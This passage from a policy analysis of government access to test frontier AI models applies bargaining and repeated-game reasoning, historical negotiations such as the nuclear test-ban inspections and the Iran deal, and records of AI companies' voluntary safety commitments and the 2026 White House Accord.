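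The White House may not be able to keep the text private indefinitely. One critic told Mitchell that the agencies involved have no executive privilege (the president's power to withhold some internal communications) and that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". Agencies can still withhold some records, including classified ones, so a successful records request might produce a heavily redacted document.

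Officials could publish more without giving away the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the benchmarks classified but adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, so developers know whether a review applies to them. Even an imperfect screen would help the small company in the invented example get a useful answer without asking.

Other reforms would let someone outside the NSA check its work. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, and publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres already work in secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, so they could look for errors in the benchmark without making it public. The agencies would still make the final decision, and the extra step would use up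 part of a window of at most 30 days unless the assessors began before the model arrived.

Uncertainty about where danger begins gives officials another reason to share what they learn. If the NSA's tests have narrowed the range of possible thresholds, developers who never hear the results will keep guessing within the wider range, and the students Barrett and Dannenberg studied cooperated badly under that kind of uncertainty. The order allows a confidential briefing for every frontier developer, which might be enough to encourage restraint if it included companies with open models and those that were not invited in August.

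## What zone-of-agreement analysis showed in other negotiations

Governments and AI developers don't disclose their negotiating limits, so nobody can check the earlier calculations against a real access window. Some older negotiations left much fuller records, and we can compare the theory with what happened in three of them, which covered nuclear tests, Iran's uranium and American regulations.

### Nuclear test inspections, 1958–63

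In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, lists doubts about verification among the problems that hampered the talks.

Underground tests caused most of the doubt because instruments outside the Soviet Union could record the tremor from an explosion but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake. The Western governments therefore wanted international teams to visit the sites of unexplained tremors, and the two sides bargained over how many visits a year the Soviet Union would allow.

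| Date | Western demand (visits a year) | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | None |
| November 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |

According to a chronology in Time, the last figures were seven for the United States and two or three for the Soviet Union. If those were the real limits, no number was acceptable to both. But the American figure had fallen by 13 in two and a half years, so seven may not have been the real minimum either. The Harvard Crimson argued in March 1963 that by asking for only seven, the United States had tacitly admitted that it needed very few.

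The earlier American numbers came from a formula. Dean (1963), the chief American negotiator, explains in a letter, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, that the United States wanted one visit for every five unexplained tremors. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such tremors a year, which would mean 12 visits. American scientists thought there were many more, and 100 tremors would mean 20 visits. With this formula, the two sides could have signed without agreeing on the number of tremors, because later measurements would settle it. American research on detection then allowed Dean to lower the number to eight or ten visits.

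Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, rejected the formula and said that each country's own instruments could identify every explosion. Dean replied that two or three visits would amount to one. Inspectors could never risk using their last visit, and after the first they would argue over whether to use another. A small quota was therefore worth much less to the United States than the same number of usable visits.

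The two men also disagreed afterwards about what Dean had offered. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy to accept an American offer of two to four visits. Kennedy answered that Dean had said eight to ten. Dean maintained that only two of those had to be in areas without earthquakes, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department account of the talks. Khrushchev's lower figure may have come from that condition. If he believed he had accepted an American offer, Kennedy's reply would have looked to him like a retreat.

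A compromise at five visits probably wouldn't have ended the dispute, because the red lines concerned who could decide to send a team. Dean wanted an unquestioned right to inspect, while Kuznetsov spoke of visits by invitation, and Moscow had earlier demanded a veto. Khrushchev also often said that more than three visits a year would amount to spying.

Other countries could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space without entering Soviet territory, so a ban on those tests didn't require inspections there. When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspection visits, and the negotiators turned to a ban that left out underground tests. The three governments signed it 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats. They also traded smaller points, with the United States giving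 up a clause permitting peaceful explosions and the Soviet Union accepting a right to withdraw from the treaty.

Leaving out the disputed term was not enough to produce a deal. By early 1960, Moscow had refused a plan that started by banning atmospheric tests, and Kennedy and the British prime minister had proposed an atmospheric ban in September 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev value an agreement more. The partial ban was also easier to accept because it restricted less. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, while the Defense Department was already preparing larger underground tests.

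### A nuclear deal with Iran

By 2012 the United States and five other powers had spent years failing to agree with Iran on limits to its nuclear programme. Many analysts blamed mistrust or poor tactics. Sebenius and Singh (2012), in *Is a Nuclear Deal with Iran Possible?*, asked instead whether there was any deal that both Iran and the United States would prefer to no deal. They based their answer on three sets of assumptions:

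- **Interests:** Iran's leaders wanted above all to stay in power, and thought that the ability to build nuclear weapons would help them do so. The United States wanted to prevent Iran from getting that ability.
- **No-deal options:** Iran expected to get there eventually, despite sanctions. The United States would then have to contain a nuclear-capable Iran or attack it. Time favoured Iran, because its programme advanced while the talks dragged on.
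- **Candidate deals:** These ranged from dismantling the programme to letting Iran have a large nuclear arsenal. In between were various limits on enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in reactors and, at much higher levels, in bombs.

Sebenius and Singh show with graphs how sanctions and incentives change the zone of agreement. In symbols, Iran accepts a deal if

D + B ≥ N − C

where D is the deal's value to Iran, B is the value of any added incentives, N is the value of having no deal, and C is the cost of sanctions or threats that continue without one.

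These invented scores show why they recommended using both tools together. Suppose the United States values having no deal at 50 points and Iran values it at 80.

| Candidate deal | Value to the United States | Value to Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 100 | 0 |
| Freeze on enrichment | 80 | 20 |
| Strong limits | 60 | 40 |
| Weak limits | 40 | 60 |
| Ability to build a bomb quickly | 25 | 75 |
| A nuclear weapon | 10 | 90 |
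| A large arsenal | 0 | 100 |

(All figures invented.)

The United States would accept nothing weaker than strong limits, and without sanctions or incentives, Iran would insist on a weapon. Sanctions would reduce the lowest value Iran would accept from 80 points to 55, but strong limits would be worth only 40 to Iran. Incentives would raise the value of strong limits to 60, which is below the minimum of 80 that applies without sanctions. With both sanctions and incentives, strong limits would be worth 60 to Iran against a minimum of 55, so a zone of agreement would exist.

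Incentives also have to be things the other side wants. In 2005 the United States dropped its objection to Iran joining the World Trade Organization, and Iran did little to pursue membership. A government that distrusts foreign trade may see such an offer as a threat. Preconditions can shrink the zone too. If Iran had to stop enriching uranium before talks could start, it would have to make a concession just to negotiate.

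The UN Security Council had demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment. Sebenius and Singh judged that the United States had quietly moved off this red line by October 2009, when it proposed to swap Iran's low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel. In 2012 it asked Iran only to stop enriching to nearly 20%. Sebenius and Singh still thought Iran valued its no-deal option more than any deal Washington would accept, and concluded that there was probably no zone of agreement. They advised the United States to keep a firm red line, make Iran's no-deal option worse, and show that an agreement would bring real benefits.

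Paul Pillar of Georgetown University, Reardon, Sebenius and Singh argued about this in the same journal in 2013. Pillar objected that Sebenius and Singh's article ranked a large arsenal as Iran's best outcome, although American intelligence didn't know whether Iran would ever decide to build a weapon. Sebenius and Singh replied that a thief may want money very much and still not have decided to rob a bank. The distinction between wanting and deciding is fair, but it doesn't show that Iran wanted an arsenal.

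Pillar's point about sanctions was stronger. He wrote that the six powers had offered almost no sanctions relief except spare parts for airliners. Sanctions make a deal more attractive only if the deal ends them. In the invented example, if the sanctions continued after an agreement, Iran would lose the 25 points either way, so they wouldn't change its decision. Sebenius and Singh answered that their framework could include sanctions relief, but they did not dispute his account of the offers.

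Robert Reardon, a researcher at Harvard, thought the list of deals should have accounted for inspections, since the United States might let Iran keep more of its programme if inspectors could detect a rush to build a bomb early enough to stop it. Sebenius and Singh replied that any deal would need inspections, and that a larger programme would be harder to inspect. Reardon also argued that threats could convince Iran's leaders that they needed a bomb. Sebenius and Singh pointed to occasions when pressure seemed to have worked, such as Iran's apparent suspension of weapons research in 2003.

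They also asked why there was still no agreement if the zone was as large as their critics believed. The lack of an agreement is weak evidence against a large zone, because their own article explains that negotiators can miss an available deal if they misjudge each other's limits.

Iran and the six powers signed an interim deal on 24 November 2013, according to The Cairo Review's *After the Iran Nuclear Deal*. The full agreement, reached in July 2015, let Iran enrich uranium up to 3.67% and keep a stock of up to 300 kilograms, both for 15 years. Iran accepted closer inspections and got relief from nuclear-related sanctions. This agreement falls under "strong limits" on the list of candidate deals.

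Both sides of the argument could cite the agreement as support. Harsh sanctions on Iran's oil and central bank had made having no deal worse for Iran, as Sebenius and Singh wanted. But the terms resembled Pillar's proposal of limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and the six powers had given up on zero enrichment. In October 2013, Singh had described a similar deal as one of two possible paths, provided that Iran could not easily reverse it. The agreement doesn't show whether a zone of agreement already existed in 2012, because the sanctions had more time to work after that and Iran elected a new president.

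Sebenius and Singh were more clearly right when they warned that future administrations or Congress might not accept a deal based on a softer American red line. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

### Writing regulations by agreement

American agencies usually draft a regulation, invite comments, and publish a final version that opponents can challenge in court. In negotiated rulemaking, companies, campaign groups and agency staff first try to agree on a draft in committee. The lawyer Philip Harter promoted this method from the early 1980s. *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2024) describes his design, in which a result normally needed every participant's consent. The agency's negotiator could explain the "default option", which was what the agency would probably do if the talks failed.

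The parties had a fairly clear no-deal alternative, which is rare. If they all preferred the agreed draft to that alternative, they should have had little reason to sue. Supporters also expected the method to save time.

Coglianese tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). Federal agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules by the end of 1996, or 0.07% of all final rules since 1983. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had produced 12 of them. An earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had found that negotiation saved the EPA 11 months on average, but it included only four negotiated rules, so Coglianese looked at the rest.

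| EPA rules | Average time in days |
|---|---|
| Four negotiated rules in the earlier study | 778 |
| All 12 completed negotiated rules | 1,013 |
| Those 12 and three still unfinished | 1,129 |
| Substantial EPA rules in general, from the earlier study | 1,108 |

Coglianese assumed that the three unfinished rules would be completed at the end of 1996. He also started counting when the agency announced that it would negotiate, which left out some preparatory work. By his method, the four rules in the earlier study took only 647 days, so any bias in his figures makes negotiation look faster.

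Coglianese found that opponents took six of the 12 negotiated rules to court, a higher rate than for EPA rules overall. One possible reason is that a committee's agreement doesn't bind anyone outside the committee. Another is that the agency still has to take public comments and write the final rule, which may differ from what the committee expected.

Harter replied in the same issue of the Duke Law Journal with *Fear of Commitment*. Coglianese quotes him calling the findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". Harter argued that counting from official notices made negotiation look slow, because some agencies had published a proposed rule long before they decided to negotiate. Coglianese answered that he had not counted from those earlier notices. Harter also objected that new legislation had delayed a rule on leaks of organic chemicals. Coglianese accepted this but pointed out that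 legislation delays ordinary rules too.

The dates that Coglianese published show how much such cases matter. Without the rule on chemical leaks, the average for the other 11 rules falls to 940 days. It falls to 781 if we also leave out a rule on protecting farmworkers from pesticides. The farmworker rule took nearly seven years, and one party walked out of the talks. Excluding it would be wrong, since a fair comparison has to count failures like a walkout. But because two rules can move the average by more than 200 days, we can't conclude much from the data about speed in either direction.

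Harter later claimed that negotiation produced better rules. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that Harter had offered no credible evidence. Coglianese also cites a study in which 85% of participants in negotiated rulemaking said the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, compared with 76% in ordinary rulemaking, a difference that was not statistically significant.

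### What applies to AI testing

The test-ban talks suggest that negotiators should settle who can order a test and on what grounds before they settle the number of days in an access window, even though days are as easy to count as inspections. Dean's worry about the last visit could also arise with AI. If an agreement let CAISI retest a released model three times a year, CAISI might save the third test in case something worse turned up.

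His formula might suit AI better than it suited the Soviet Union. A developer that expects its model to do well and a government that expects more trouble could both accept a 20-day testing window that grows by five days for each serious unexplained result, up to 40 days (invented figures). They would need someone to decide what counts as unexplained, a decision the Western draft treaty left to an official of an international commission.

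Developers' fear of leaks resembles the Soviet fear of spies. In 1962 Soviet and American scientists suggested automatic recording stations as a less intrusive check than on-site visits, but Kennedy's advisers said the stations could not replace visits. Developers could likewise run an outside tester's automated tests on their own machines and hand over only the results, but the tester could not then investigate a strange answer.

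Partial deals are easiest where outsiders can check compliance for themselves. For AI, this favours commitments about public launches over commitments about internal use of models. But just as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground testing to continue, an agreement that covers only launches would allow a developer to use a dangerous model in-house.

In legal authority, negotiated rulemaking is the closest of the three cases to talks between the American government and American developers, because American law binds those developers but never bound the Soviet Union or Iran. Britain's position is more like that of a government in arms talks, because the American developers whose models it wants to test can keep unreleased models in the United States.

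AI models also change much faster than bombs or pollution rules did. The 35 negotiated rules took 835 days on average. A committee that began work 835 days before OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 would have started in March 2024, when the company's best model was a version of GPT-4. An agreement about one named model would be out of date before the parties signed it, so they need a procedure for future models, even though neither side can know what those models will do.

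The cases differ most in who has the expertise. American scientists understood nuclear explosions from their own weapons programme and could study tremors without help from Soviet engineers. AI testers rely on the developer's engineers, and a government can't easily secure their full cooperation with threats. A government would therefore gain less in talks over AI testing from following Sebenius and Singh's advice to make the other side's no-deal option worse.

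## Whether voluntary commitments hold

Two sides that sign a deal inside the zone of agreement may not both still want it a month later. In the invented negotiation, the developer gains 24 points from a 32-day access window. Suppose a rival then announces its own launch, and the developer now loses 4 points instead of 2 for each day of testing after the fourteenth. The same window is then worth 60 − 4 × 18 = −12 points. The developer was right to sign, but it would now prefer to withdraw, which a voluntary scheme allows.

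Test results can also change the payoffs. Analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* thought companies might worry that security officials would judge a model risky and slow its release. If the developer in the example saw a 20% chance of a delay costing 120 points, the expected loss would cancel its 24-point gain. It might still comply with the wording of the deal but hand over an early checkpoint or answer testers' questions slowly. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that either was a breach.

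### When keeping a promise pays

Game theorists study such promises as repeated games, in which the same parties meet again and again. Suppose a developer can gain g points by breaking its promise once, perhaps by launching before the testers have finished. The government then stops cooperating for good, which costs the developer v points in every later period. If the developer's discount factor is δ, the lost cooperation is worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). The developer therefore keeps its promise if

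g ≤ δv/(1 − δ)

If g is 30 and v is 5, δ has to be at least 30/35, or about 0.857.

This assumes the government notices every breach. If it notices only a fraction q of them, the right-hand side shrinks to qδv/(1 − δ), and the developer has to care more about the future to keep its commitment.

| Situation | Lowest δ at which the promise holds |
|---|---|
| g = 30, v = 5, every breach noticed | 0.857 |
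| The gain from a breach doubles to 60 | 0.923 |
| Cooperation is worth only 2 points a period | 0.938 |
| The government notices half of all breaches | 0.923 |
| The government notices a quarter of all breaches | 0.960 |

(All figures invented.)

The discount factor also has to include the chance that the deal survives. A developer may value next year's points at 95% of this year's, but if there is a one-in-five chance that a new administration or a reorganisation will end the deal first, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is too low for any row of the table. Developers have less reason to keep their commitments when a government keeps replacing its testers and reopening its agreements, as the US government did with CAISI's.

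Voluntary commitments are harder to sustain when everyone knows when they will end. If everyone were certain that a scheme would stop after the fifth launch, nothing would deter cheating on the fifth. Good behaviour on the fourth would then earn no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier launch. The 2023 White House commitments at least avoided this problem, because nobody knew when regulation would replace them.

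A government's threat to stop cooperating after a breach also has to be believable. If it ends the testing relationship, it can no longer test the developer's next model, so the developer may reasonably expect the government to forgive the breach.

### How companies did on the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models in search of flaws. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. The scores were based only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

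The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13.3%.

The researchers gave a company a zero wherever they found no public evidence, even if it had done the work in private. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Some high scores are also weak evidence of compliance. The average for watermarking and similar measures was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no audio or images got the points automatically.

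The indicators closest to government testing had some of the lowest scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. They were also the only companies to show they had tested for every risk listed in the commitments. All 16 companies, however, reported their models' capabilities. That fits the repeated-game condition, since a company gains nothing by breaking a promise to describe what its product can do.

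Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights (a model's parameters), with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but the higher figure can't be right. The top score was 66.7%, so even if all five companies that scored above zero had reached it, the average would have been only 20.8%. The low scores partly reflect secrecy, since publishing security details could help thieves. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

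We can't tell from the scores whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as thoroughly without the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it.

### The Seoul commitments and disputed disclosures

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a promise that outsiders could check more easily. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define which risks the company considered intolerable and what the company would do if a model came close to them. In extreme cases, it would not develop or deploy the model.

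Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments. Eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) appeared that November. Anyone could see that the frameworks were missing, but the commitments carried no penalty, so the eight companies lost little beyond some reputation.

The published frameworks were also weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed all 12 against 65 weighted criteria. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Many promises were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes a similar criticism, and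 notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

Disputes over late or missing test results have mostly been about definitions. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies could defend themselves because nobody had settled in advance which releases needed a report. An agreement could avoid most of these arguments by making the report due on the day any customer first gets the model, whatever the company calls that version.

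### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

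Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A harsher criticism is that a pledge to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and that Anthropic withdrew its pledge as that moment was getting closer.

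The repeated-game condition makes the decision unsurprising. A company that ends a pause while its rivals are still training gains a great deal and gives up very little, because pausing alone would not have stopped the rivals from building the same thing.

Two days later Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the military use of Claude, which it said could cost it billions of dollars. The company was therefore willing to risk losing money to keep some of its promises. One likely difference is that Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons on its own, whereas slowing down the industry required other companies to act too. A promise to pause if named competitors also paused would have been easier to keep, but Anthropic would have needed a way to check that they had paused.

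Anthropic did at least announce the change, which OpenAI did not do when it fell short of its 20% compute pledge.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes a two-page text with four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

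- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

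The accord's four layers cover training as well as release, which is more than CAISI's agreements or the June executive order secured. But the findings go to the company's own board, and none of the layers gives the government access to a model or requires the company to delay a launch while it deals with a bad result. The accord also doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard points out, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

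The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei told reporters the same day that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

The accord added little for some signatories. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use independent evaluators. The government's position changed more, because administration officials had distrusted many of the groups best placed to do the evaluations, partly over their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down.

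Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both comply with the accord even if their audits differed greatly in quality. One could hire the firm that helped design its controls and give it a narrow list of things to check. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but none of the four layers addresses her objection.

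In early November 2026, the administration had still not said how it would monitor companies' compliance. Its AI task force had adopted a charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) writes in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biological risks and the control of models.

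The six companies set their first deadlines at the meeting on 3 December. CNA reports that they agreed to hire auditors and, by 31 December, to form their internal teams and announce how they would implement the controls. OpenAI had already signed contracts with outside evaluators in November.

None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so nobody could yet measure compliance. The dates are still useful because they make some breaches visible. In January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, though finding out whether the auditor saw enough to form an opinion will be much harder.

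### Whether the tester can be trusted

Developers cooperate with government testers partly because they expect fair treatment, and the public relies on those testers for honest results. In November 2026, two former officials cast doubt on both when they told the Associated Press that officials at CAISSI, the renamed CAISI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals.

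The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions. Its statement described Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and the report he had commissioned on risks. The plan to move three senior CAISSI officials had become public a month earlier. At the time, a White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI, according to Reuters.

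That aim makes sense for an office whose findings might have to stop a launch within days, and some people outside the administration think the move could bring the center more prominence and money. But the arrangement followed months of political pressure. In April the White House asked the center's director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he had started. Hindustan Times reports that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. If they were right, a dispute with a company whose models the center tests had determined who led the center. His successor left after a few months.

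In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. The center kept testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross's work.

No public evidence suggests that anyone has altered a test result, but because the results are not published, outsiders would be unlikely to find out if someone had. Critics fear that officials will soften findings, and a developer in dispute with the White House may fear that officials will exaggerate a finding to punish it. Either suspicion makes a clean result less valuable, which lowers v in the repeated-game condition and gives developers less reason to hand over their best models.

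In American car safety, by contrast, government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards, so a manufacturer that disputes a rating can argue about the evidence. CAISI couldn't publish everything, since some of its tests use classified information, but it could publish its conclusions and a general account of its methods. Congress could also give its director a fixed term.

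The accord has made the center's job less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies also set up their own evaluation teams and hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a company can't dismiss a government tester the way it can an evaluator it has hired, though that advantage disappears if the White House can dismiss the tester whenever it likes.

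### Making promises harder to break

**Publication** is meant to make breaches more likely to be noticed, but the evidence that it works is mixed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a university project, scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers asked companies to submit reports. It then fell to about 41 in the 2025 edition, which used different indicators and companies. Public scoring seems able to increase disclosure for a while. But companies choose what to publish, and a document about their safeguards can't establish that the safeguards work.

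**Independent audits** deal with that problem if the auditor really is independent. The best evidence comes from an experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

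Under the White House Accord, companies hire their own auditors, an arrangement that failed for pollution audits in Gujarat. An industry fund that assigned auditors to companies would improve on this at little cost. AI auditors would still need more help from the companies than pollution auditors need to measure smoke from a chimney.

Like California's vetoed SB 1047, SB 315 in Illinois is an attempt to make independent audits a legal duty instead of a voluntary promise. A legal duty stops a company from cancelling its audits after a bad one, but it doesn't by itself make the auditor independent. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one the next year.

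Procurement conditions turn a promise into a contract term. American defence contractors, for example, must report their compliance with a set of cybersecurity requirements on a scale from −203 to 110. One of them, MORSECORP, gave itself 104. An outside consultant later put the score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had misled the government. The contract did not ensure accurate reporting, but it gave the government a way to recover money.

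Conditions attached to government contracts reach only companies that want government business, and officials can misuse them. A developer might hesitate to tie its testing commitments to a contract after the Department of War tried to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

Penalties can deter cheating when the value of future cooperation is too low to do so alone. If a developer gains 30 points by cheating (g), cooperation is worth 5 points per round (v), and the discount factor (δ) is 0.8, a developer caught cheating would lose future cooperation worth 20 points. A penalty of 10 would then be enough to deter it if detection were certain. If the government caught only one breach in four, the penalty would have to be 100, because the expected loss would be a quarter of 120, or 30. Better detection can therefore reduce the need for a very large fine.

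New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. Even the EU's larger fines might not deter a company that expected to earn far more by launching first. Neither law punishes a company for breaking a purely voluntary promise.

Planned renegotiation helps when a party no longer benefits from keeping its promise. In the example that opened this section, the rival's launch made a 32-day window worse for the developer than no deal. But at a loss of 4 points a day, the developer would still accept up to 29 days, and the government still needed only 20. The Nash solution would now be 24.5 days, leaving the developer with 18 points and the government with 4.5. A clause that reopened the terms after a rival's launch could save the deal. The trigger should be a public event, so that a developer can't invoke the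 clause merely by claiming that delay now hurts it more.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. It required regular scientific reviews and let its members adjust the limits without negotiating a new treaty. Members first agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and within five years they agreed that developed countries would stop producing them almost entirely by 1996.

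Reopening a deal can also weaken it. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge through an ordinary revision of its own policy, which needed no government's consent. An agreement between a developer and a government can require both to approve any change, and can keep the old terms in force until they do.
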